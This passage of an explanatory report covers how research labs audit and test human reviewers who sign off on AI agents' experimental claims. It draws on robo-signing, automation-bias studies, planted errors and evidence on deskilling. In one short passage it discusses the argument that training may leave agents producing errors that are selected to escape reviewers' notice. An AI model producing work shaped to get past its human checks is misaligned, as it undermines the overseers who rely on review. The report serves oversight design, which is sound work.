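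Once a second person confirms a failure, the signer withdraws the entry and the software recalculates the chain grades above it. Somebody still has to reread each conclusion that depended on the entry and tell whoever relied on that conclusion. The lab should also check other entries that used the same script, dataset or agent, because a script that mislabelled one run has probably mislabelled others.

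### How many re-runs are enough

Suppose the lab wants to check the 160 claims that its reviewers verified without understanding, out of its 400 for the month. It re-runs 30 and finds no failures. If a share *p* of all such claims would fail, the chance of 30 clean re-runs is roughly (1 − *p*)³⁰. At *p* = 10% this is about 4%, so a failure rate that high would be hard to square with the result. The 95% limit is the rate at which the chance drops to exactly 5%:

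(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean re-runs, or 10% here. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 clean re-runs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁸ is just over.

This treats the 160 claims as a sample from an endless supply. In fact each re-run also leaves fewer unchecked claims, which helps. If 13 of the 160 were faulty, the chance that a random 30 would miss them all is

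(130/160) × (129/159) × … × (118/148) ≈ 6.0%.

With 14 faulty claims it drops to 4.7%. The lab can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most 13 claims would fail.

| Clean re-runs | Limit for an endless supply | Limit for these 160 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 13 claims (8.1%) |
| 49 | 5.9% | 7 claims (4.4%) |
| 59 | 5.0% | 6 claims (3.8%) |

With the correction, 49 clean re-runs are enough to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more. The limits hold even if errors cluster, as long as the sample is random and re-running a result would expose any error in it.

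A single failure in the sample of 30 greatly raises the limit on how many of the 160 claims could be faulty, to 22, or about 14%. Correcting the claim that failed doesn't restore the old limit, because the sample has shown that such errors occur.

Small groups of claims are harder to vouch for. If the lab re-runs ten of its 40 understood claims and all ten pass, up to nine of the 40 could still fail. It might be better to re-run all 40 or to combine several months. Fifteen re-runs a month give 60 in four months, which is enough to limit the failure rate to about 5% over the whole period if all of them pass. But that limit applies to the four-month average, which could hide a bad final month if the lab had switched to a new agent by then.

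The results of an audit are most useful if readers see them next to the grade, for example "V1: no failures in 30 re-runs, November". *VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with a database that AI agents extracted from papers on solar cells. Each category of data has a measured accuracy, and the system withholds conclusions that depend on categories with low accuracy, such as how long the cells last. The accuracy applies to the category, not to any single value. Similarly, a clean audit is a reason to trust V1 entries in general, but a manager relying on one entry for an important decision should still ask for it to be re-run.

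### Correct results, careless signatures

A re-run tests the result, not whether the signer understood it. The undergraduates who reproduce economics papers to the last decimal may not be able to explain the statistics, and nobody asks them to. If they signed a record, an honest grade for their understanding would be U0.

An audit can also miss a reviewer who checks nothing. Suppose 2% of an agent's claims are wrong and a reviewer signs all of them unread. Re-running 30 of that reviewer's entries, chosen at random, would turn up no errors about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). That chance rises as agents improve, reaching 86% at an error rate of 0.5%. To catch such a reviewer, a lab needs a test whose result depends on the reviewer's own work, such as planting errors to see whether the reviewer finds them.

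## Finding sign-offs with no real review behind them

A sign-off is *empty* if the signer didn't do the check it describes. Most people who sign this way drift into it because the queue is too long, almost everything in it turns out to be fine, they trust whatever prepared the work, or a manager is waiting for the approval. The best-documented case comes from the US mortgage industry, where long queues and impatient managers were enough to cause empty sign-offs without any AI involved.

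### Robo-signing

In 23 US states and jurisdictions, a lender that wants to repossess a house has to go to court. The lender typically files an affidavit, in which an employee swears to have personal knowledge of what the borrower owes. Judges routinely ruled on the papers without a trial, so if the employee hadn't checked the figures, there was a good chance nobody had.

In 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer defending a Maine homeowner for free, noticed the name Jeffrey Stephan on several documents from the lender GMAC. Cox questioned Stephan under oath that June and learned that he signed without verifying anything, according to the ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered ‘Robo-Signer,’ Halting Foreclosures in 23 States*. Stephan had described the same routine in a Florida case six months earlier, but this time Cox posted the testimony to an email list for consumer lawyers. It soon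 reached a Florida lawyer's blog, which called Stephan the "New Robo Signer" (Mother Jones, 2010).

The US housing department, HUD, had insured many such loans, and its auditors examined the five largest companies that managed them. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (HUD Office of Inspector General, 2012) defines robo-signing as signing "automatically without performing a due diligence review or verification of the facts". Stephan testified to signing 400 affidavits a day, or one every 72 seconds over an eight-hour day, and up to 10,000 a month.

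*Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (HUD Office of Inspector General, 2012) describes how documents at the bank came to be signed without real review. Some signers got through 600 documents a day, and most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. Several had the title "vice president of loan documentation", which let them sign but carried no other duties. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and a bank counter.

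Signers told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload, but management cut the time allowed from about a week to a day or two. An email encouraged signers to set aside 30 minutes a day, and they often had more than 100 affidavits to finish in a morning. On those mornings, anyone who kept to the half-hour had less than 18 seconds for each affidavit.

One mid-level manager tried to find out how many staff it would take to do the job properly. She and her team began a planned two-week trial in which they read and verified every affidavit before signing it. Within days they had a backlog, and senior managers noticed and told her to stop.

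A second signature, from a notary, didn't help. Notaries are supposed to watch people sign, but the bank's notaries routinely didn't, and some stamped up to 1,000 documents a day. A lab that adds a witness to each entry gains little if the witness has as many entries to get through as the reviewer.

Three of the five companies paused foreclosures in the autumn of 2010. In February 2012 the US government and 49 states announced a $25 billion settlement with all five. The settlement required signers to review the evidence themselves and employers to train them. Another firm, Lender Processing Services, had taken part in a scheme to file more than a million fraudulently signed mortgage documents. It agreed to pay $35 million, according to the Justice Department's *Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. to Pay $35 Million*, and a judge later sentenced one of its former executives to five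 years in prison.

The mortgage companies argued that the defects were technical because the facts in the affidavits were true, but auditors found debts that were unsupported or wrongly added up at two of the five. Even an affidavit with the right figures was false in one respect, since it stated that somebody had checked them. A V2 grade on an unread claim is false in the same way, whether or not the claim is true.

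### When almost everything is right

A research lab is unlikely to ask anyone to sign 400 entries a day, but its reviewers can still stop checking because most of what they read is correct. In the lab from the earlier budget, three reviewers share 200 claims a month, or about 67 each. If 2% of the claims are wrong, each reviewer sees one or two errors a month. If agents improve and the error rate falls to 0.5%, each reviewer sees about one error every three months. A reviewer who approves everything is then right 99.5% of the time and seldom hears about the errors.

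People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes "limited attention and throughput" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. The others are judgement that is biased and shifts with context, disagreement about values, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of the expertise to verify the work. Voudouris and colleagues point out that every stage of alignment training depends on human judgements, and that researchers have hardly examined what those judgements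 are like.

Hiring more reviewers would mainly relieve the shortage of attention. Someone who can't picture how the results would have looked if the claim were false can spend a day on an entry and still have no way of noticing the error. The tests of understanding that include questions about what would invalidate a result are aimed at this weakness, so a lab shouldn't drop them first when time runs short.

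### How often people follow a machine that is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in fields such as aviation both act on a system's bad advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A reviewer of an agent's paper could make both errors.

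In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time while answering short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. (In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) The 1,372 participants, some in a university laboratory and some online, answered seven puzzles and could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. At random, it gave them either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

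People chose to consult the assistant on just over half of the puzzles, and the 73.2% covers only the cases in which they did and it was wrong. In 19.7% of these cases they rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, and in another 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. Nobody had asked them to review anything, most had little to gain from being right, and the assistant's wrong answer was the one they were already inclined to give. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a professional reviewer would miss an error.

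In the same experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They did better, but still followed the faulty assistant in 57.9% of cases. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the assistant was wrong about half the time.

Professionals do better, but by less than one might hope. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures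 were 82.3% and 45.5%. The drop may not be entirely because the advice came from an AI. In a study of medical advice by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice made people less accurate under either label.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports the experiment closest to a reviewer's job. The researchers gave 416 online raters almost 4,000 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Some raters worked alone. Some saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Others worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had mostly filled in. Three raters voted on each question.

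| Share of questions the raters got right | Alone | With Claude's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions that Claude got wrong by itself | 36.7% | 20.6% |

The overall score barely changed because Claude's help on the questions it could answer offset the damage on the others. Gemini's help raised the overall score slightly, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, a drop similar to the one with Claude. A lab that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy would miss this drop, even though it employs reviewers mainly for the cases where the model is wrong. Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the raters may explain part of the effect.

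*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found none had experts doing their usual kind of work. But Dratsch's radiologists showed automation bias when reading mammograms, so expertise on a familiar task evidently isn't enough to prevent it. Expertise probably helps more when the expert will have to answer for the result.

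A lab can also change what reviewers see, and when. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people the evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their own judgement first. They didn't test either idea in their experiment, but both are easy to try. For example, Brandt could recount the monitor's flags before opening the agent's summary, and the software could keep the summary closed until Brandt had entered a total.

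### Mistakes put there on purpose

None of these experiments measures how often a particular lab's reviewers catch mistakes. The lab can measure this by inserting known mistakes, called *planted errors*.

Airport security has worked this way for decades. Software occasionally projects a fictional gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener raises the alarm or fails to, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and logs the result, so nobody searches the bag for it. Screeners also see threats more often this way, which should help, since Wolfe's volunteers often missed rare targets.

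Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ* inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two on average. Requiring some reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many weaknesses they found, which suggests that a signature may not make people more careful.

Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger version in 2008. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and recruited more than 600 *BMJ* reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on weaknesses in peer review, the reviewers found on average 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors in each paper, roughly 30%. Training may not raise that share much, since *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the results of attempts to improve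 peer review as mixed.

These reviewers were volunteers judging a whole paper, and some may have stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject it. A reviewer with one claim and an hour to check it should do better, but the lab has to measure how much better.

### Twelve out of twenty

Suppose a lab plants 20 errors among the claims one reviewer checks over several months, and the reviewer catches 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%.

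In the same months the reviewer also found 9 real errors. If the catch rate for real errors is 60% as well, the total number of real errors in those claims is about

9 / 0.60 = 15,

so about 6 of them are still there. The estimate depends heavily on the catch rate.

| Catch rate for real errors | Estimated total | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 78%, the top of the interval | 11 or 12 | 2 or 3 |
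| 60% | 15 | 6 |
| 39%, the bottom of the interval | 23 | 14 |
| 20%, if real errors are a third as easy to see as planted ones | 45 | 36 |

To narrow the margin to 10 percentage points either way, the lab would need about 92 planted errors per reviewer. Each planted error takes about an hour to check, so planting 20 a month among three reviewers uses 5% of the lab's 400 monthly reviewing hours. At that rate, each reviewer reaches 20 errors in three months and 92 in about 14.

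Finding someone who doesn't read the entries is much quicker. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 60% would miss five planted errors in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), so five misses in a row are a good reason to talk to the reviewer. The lab also has to count the sound claims each reviewer objects to, because someone who rejects everything will catch all 20 planted errors.

A missed error is informative only if the check the signer promised should have caught it. For a V1 entry, the lab might attach a run of monitor 3.1 to a claim about monitor 3.2, which anyone who compared the claim with its artefact would notice. A subtle flaw in the monitor's training data would be an unfair test at V1, because signers at that level don't promise to look for it.

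### Why real AI errors may be harder to see

The table includes the last row because people can only plant errors they have thought of. If training leaves agents with the errors that reviewers overlook, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, then the real errors in an agent's paper have been selected for being hard to notice, unlike the planted ones. It is easy to plant a changed number or a swapped label, but harder to plant a mistaken assumption shared by ten papers, because no single entry contains the mistake.

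Peer review provides weak evidence that real defects are harder to catch than planted ones. Reviewers in Schroter's experiment caught about 30% of the planted errors, while *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers spotted only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials. The papers and the defects were different, so the gap could have other causes.

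The lab can make its planted errors more realistic by reusing agents' real mistakes. Good sources include failed re-runs and withdrawn entries, especially those a first reviewer had signed, and the misleading first abstract of Fujimura's wetlands study. But somebody eventually caught these mistakes, and the ones nobody has caught may be of another kind. The lab should therefore treat 6 undetected errors as closer to a minimum than a best guess. It should also report the catch rate separately for wrong numbers, wrong runs and missing assumptions, since a reviewer may be excellent at catching wrong numbers but poor at noticing missing assumptions.

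### Keeping planted errors out of the results

A planted error could cause an accident if it ended up in a safety case. The safest method is to plant it in a copy of the claim with its own entry number, while the genuine claim waits for a proper review. The software tracks which entries are copies and prevents any other entry from depending on them. As in baggage screening, it reveals the error as soon as the reviewer signs or objects, before anyone warns a manager or rewrites a report because of it.

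Agents need the same protection as people. An agent that reads the lab's shared files may find the false claim and build its next experiment on it, so the lab has to keep the copies where agents can't read them.

Someone who doesn't review claims should keep the list of planted errors and record its content hash in advance. Otherwise someone could tell a reviewer who missed a real error that it was planted, or a team could tell an auditor the same thing. Before any release, the person who keeps the list confirms that every copy is closed.

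The lab should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not where. If they found out by accident, they would reasonably feel tricked and might start to treat every oddity in an agent's work as another test.

### Cheaper warning signs

The software already holds data that may point to sign-offs with no real review, and collecting it takes almost no extra work. Each sign has innocent explanations, and each becomes less reliable once people know their appraisal depends on it.

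| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What happens if staff are judged by it |
|---|---|---|
| Very little time per entry | The reviewer already knew the dataset, or worked outside the software | People leave the entry open while they answer email |
| Everything approved | The claims were right | People object to commas, or reject a few sound claims each month |
| The same wording in many entries | The reviewer made the same check on similar claims | People have an AI rephrase the sentence |
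| Many signatures within minutes | The reviewer checked all week and signed on Friday | People spread the signatures out |

The share of claims a reviewer approves is especially easy to misread. If 2% of claims are wrong, a flawless reviewer who checks 67 claims in a month has a 26% chance of seeing no errors, and will then correctly approve everything. Long review times are also a poor guide to review quality, since Shi and colleagues found that raters who took much longer were not consistently more accurate.

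Extreme values are still worth a look. At one hour per verified claim, a reviewer who signs 60 V2 entries in a day can't have done what the entries describe, just as nobody could have checked 600 affidavits. The best use of these signs is to choose which entries to re-run or which reviewers to question in person, and to keep them out of appraisals. (The catch rate for planted errors isn't immune either. A reviewer whose bonus depends on it will learn what planted errors look like and hunt for those.)

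### Reasons to overstate a grade

Planted errors expose reviewers who don't look at the work. They are less effective against a reviewer who knows they only looked briefly but writes V2 anyway because a release is due. Most of the Wells Fargo signers knew that their statements were untrue, and several had complained about it, but they signed because it was their job.

Legal worries can have the same effect. If a released model does harm, an entry that reads "accepted; no person has verified it" is dated evidence that the lab knew about the gap. A cautious lawyer might prefer a higher grade, vaguer wording or no record at all. The mortgage companies got into trouble for swearing to checks that nobody had made, which is a reason not to record a higher grade. Their experience doesn't show how a court would treat an honest admission that nobody had verified a claim the work depended on, so a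 lab should get legal advice on this before it starts the record.

The law may also deter less than one would expect. In the case Cox brought to light, the judge found that the affidavit was submitted in bad faith, dismissed the foreclosure and ordered GMAC to pay nearly $24,000 in legal fees, but the lender could try again with proper documents. Glenn Jordan reported in the *Press Herald* that Maine's highest court declined to find contempt, noting that no state or federal court had ever found it over a bad-faith affidavit. For a company whose employee signed up to 10,000 affidavits a month, paying an occasional bill of that size was cheaper than checking them all. The large penalties came years into the practice, after a volunteer happened to ask the right question.

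Blame can also distort grades downwards. If reviewers get into trouble when a claim they signed fails, but not when they left it at "accepted", sensible reviewers will sign as little as possible. A lab can reduce both distortions by holding reviewers responsible for doing the checks they list. Reviewers should be able to withdraw an entry without penalty if they made those checks and missed a subtle error, but not if they never opened the logs.

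Managers need limits too. The person who wants the release shouldn't choose the reviewer or set the review deadline, and any request to raise a grade should be recorded in the entry. The lab could also run an official version of the study that Wells Fargo stopped, in which reviewers check everything properly for two weeks and the lab times them. If verification takes 1.6 hours per claim instead of one, the monthly budget of 160 hours covers 100 claims, and the other 60 go into the record as accepted.

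## Keeping reviewers able to understand the work

A U2 grade records what a reviewer could do on the day of the test. Suppose J. Brandt reaches U2 on the sabotage monitor in December and then spends six months approving other work by agents. By June, Brandt may no longer be able to explain why the monitor flags fewer attempts when a different model writes them, but the entry will still read U2.

*Deskilling* is losing a skill through disuse. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire it at all, typically because a machine now does the work that people used to learn from. Both make an old grade misleading. After deskilling, the signer can no longer do what the grade describes. With never-skilling, the signer may be as good as ever, but once they leave, the lab may have nobody who can examine the claim again, though a reader will assume it does. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, notes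 that deskilling is relatively easy to detect because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier score for comparison.

### What automation leaves for people

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how this happens in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the hardest cases. When something goes wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice, because the machine does the routine work.

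Bainbridge argues that classroom teaching doesn't solve this, because people develop such knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and recall it more easily the more often they use it. The first people to supervise an automated plant do well because they used to run it by hand, which their successors never did. Alignment research may be at a similar stage, since most people who now review agents' experiments learned by running their own.

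Bainbridge also warned that although managers often make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge based this argument on how memory and practice work, and did not measure any loss of skill. The argument applies well to a lab that ranks its claims and sends people only the hard ones, because reviewers then seldom see the routine results that would teach them what a normal result looks like.

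### Pilots without the autopilot

Aviation has long dealt with people losing skills to automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls fairly well, even those who rarely practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, and only one of the 16 completed the navigation exercise without a significant error.

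The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A reviewer can likewise notice an odd number and not follow it up. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors.

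Casner and colleagues had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer tested the same pilots before and after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their control skills, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills deteriorated significantly.

Control skills may fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and found that groups with different amounts of practice differed in how precisely they flew a manual approach. The groups also differed in rank and type of route, so practice may not explain all the gap. Pilots are poor judges of their own decline. In a study by Gillen (2010), 30 airline pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill but flew all five basic manoeuvres below the standard for their licence.

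### Colonoscopies after the arrival of AI

The best-known evidence on whether using AI weakens skill comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

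This was an observational study without a control group, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the drop. The doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with the AI on, a lower rate than before the centres introduced it. That difference could be chance, but we would expect it if the patients or the workload had changed.

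*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
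| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one.

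The two studies also measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a research lab, where reviewers will keep switching between assisted and unassisted work.

Other results are mixed or reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline, though the doctors were also gaining experience during that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better later, but their study was retrospective and included only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review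 of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Evidence about never-skilling is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software developers worked on two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

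The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code particularly need. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

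Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
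| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People in the first three groups did about as well as those without AI, or better. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may have asked better questions. The groups were also very small. The trial shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but gives much weaker evidence about which habits prevent the loss. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered later.

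*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues that assigned about a thousand secondary-school students to an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints, or no AI. On a later exam without AI, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the no-AI group, while the hints group showed no detectable loss. In another trial, by Barcaui, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

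Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found that access to an assistant raised people's scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. Fan concludes that the effect varies with how people use AI, but that nobody has yet shown that the variation is caused by whether the person or the AI does the thinking.

Performance with AI is a poor guide to performance without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI, and found that predictions from the assisted period overestimated how well they did afterwards. People may do worse partly because they give up sooner, as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) suggests. In that study, 667 people solved fraction problems, some of them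 with help from GPT-5 that was removed before the last three problems. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show a lasting loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the same point about such experiments generally and cites one that found no later loss of skill.

None of these studies tested working researchers. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, warns that junior scientists may lose skills, but bases this partly on the coding trial. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that a field that hands all its research to AI would eventually stop producing experts. It recommends that students reproduce known results by hand even when a model can predict them. The advice is sensible, but nobody has measured how much skill it would preserve.

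### Cognitive debt

A team can lose its understanding of a project even if no member forgets anything. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term *cognitive debt* for the gap between what a system has become and what the people responsible for it understand. Technical debt, by contrast, refers to shortcuts in the code itself. Code can be clean and pass every test even though the team no longer knows why it works as it does.

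Storey noticed this in student teams building software quickly. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could hardly change anything without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but none could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts fitted together. In an interview for LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* (2026), Storey describes a team in which one student supervised the AI and everyone else relied on that student, who did not understand the code either.

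These are a teacher's observations, without a comparison group. Some programmers objected that clear specifications and careful reviews would prevent the problem, as they always have. Storey agrees in principle but says AI makes adding code so easy that even a disciplined team has to slow down deliberately.

Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, studied a similar problem in 621 diary entries by 207 students on an eight-week course in Sweden. Students described four habits that left them understanding less than they needed to:

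- accepting code without knowing why it worked
- using code from an AI that couldn't see the rest of the project
- relying on AI instead of working through errors
- failing to check its answers

The last problem was partly a result of the others. People need to know a subject to spot mistakes in it, and these students had often turned to AI because they didn't know the subject. Some avoided the problem by rewriting AI code themselves before using it.

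The diaries are good evidence of what such habits look like, but not of how common they are or how much they reduce understanding, since Ahmad relied on students' own accounts and didn't test them.

LeadDev also covered a survey of 96 former interns by the software company Infobip. Those who interned before the AI tools arrived rated their growth in technical skill at 2.50 points, while later interns rated theirs at 1.56. Self-ratings are weak evidence, and the earlier interns may have counted what they learned after their internships.

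A lab already has some protection against cognitive debt if at least one person has to understand the step from the premises to the release. Storey suggests putting a diagram of the system on the wall and asking who can explain each part. A lab could do the same with its map of claims, asking who can explain each claim and each arrow connecting claims.

### Expiry dates, re-tests and practice

The following procedures borrow from these fields. Nobody has tested any of them on an understanding record.

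| Procedure | Closest existing practice or proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on understanding grades | Pilots may not fly on instruments after six months without doing so | Mental skills had declined after four months in the 1971 study |
| Re-testing | Airlines' recurrent training | Pilots who had practised with odd instrument readings handled new failures no better |
| Regular unassisted work | Some airlines let pilots switch off the automation; Infobip gives interns occasional AI-free checks | Pilots' precision varied with practice; no trial with researchers |
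| Two people who understand each load-bearing claim | Storey suggests at least one for each AI-written change | None |
| Hand-over test | Ahmad suggests that students explain their code aloud | None |

Only the understanding grade needs an expiry date. If Brandt recounted the monitor's flags in November, that will still be true in ten years, so V2 stands until somebody changes or withdraws the entry. U2 describes an ability, so the entry should give the date of the test and the date the grade lapses. After the grade lapses, the software treats the claim as U0 when it calculates a chain grade, but still displays the old result.

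Six months, borrowed from aviation, is a reasonable first guess for the expiry date. If almost everyone passes after six months, the lab can wait longer, and if many fail, it should test sooner.

The earlier test took about three person-hours, including the questioner's time. A lab that understands 40 new claims a month accumulates 480 in a year. Re-testing each of them every six months would mean 80 tests a month, which would take 240 of the lab's 400 hours. If the lab re-tests only 40 claims that support a current decision and lets the other grades lapse, it needs about seven tests a month, which take some 20 hours.

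The questions have to be new each time, because a reviewer who remembers last year's four predictions could pass without understanding anything. Casner and colleagues suspect that the pilots' training didn't help because it covered only a few familiar failures. The lab might also let people who fail reread the entry for an hour and try again. A reviewer who passes on the second try is good enough for most decisions, since a manager can usually wait an hour, unlike a pilot in an emergency.

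Re-tests show whether a skill has faded, and unassisted work may keep it from fading. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. Each of the lab's three reviewers could work without AI for one day a month, which would take about 24 hours in total, or 6% of the budget. They could use the day to re-run results for the monthly audit, so the lab gets some useful work from it. Debugging a broken experiment would be especially good practice, given how far the AI users fell behind on debugging.

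Someone has to supervise these sessions. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. But the results of the sessions should stay out of appraisals. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that pilots are discouraged from practising by hand because they fear monitoring software will flag their flying.

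New reviewers need a different rule, because they have no skill to maintain yet. For their first few months, they could write their own analysis before opening the agent's, and use AI only for hints and explanations. The trial by Bastani and colleagues gives some support for using hints, though its participants were teenagers learning mathematics.

### Forty claims and one reviewer each

A lab can also lose understanding when reviewers leave. In a hypothetical lab, 40 understood claims each have one qualified reviewer, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of leaving within the year. If the lab does nothing, on average 40 × 0.2 = 8 claims will have nobody left who understands them.

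Suppose a second person also understands each claim. If the two decide independently whether to leave, the chance that both leave is 0.2² = 4%, and the average number of claims left with no one who understands them falls to 1.6.

But colleagues often leave for the same reason, such as a cancelled project or a rival that hires the whole team. Suppose such an event has a 10% chance of happening each year and takes everyone on the team. To keep each person's total risk at 20%, the chance *q* of leaving for some other reason has to satisfy 0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2, so *q* is about 0.111. The chance of losing both people is then

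0.1 + 0.9*q*² ≈ 0.111,

which leaves 4.4 claims uncovered.

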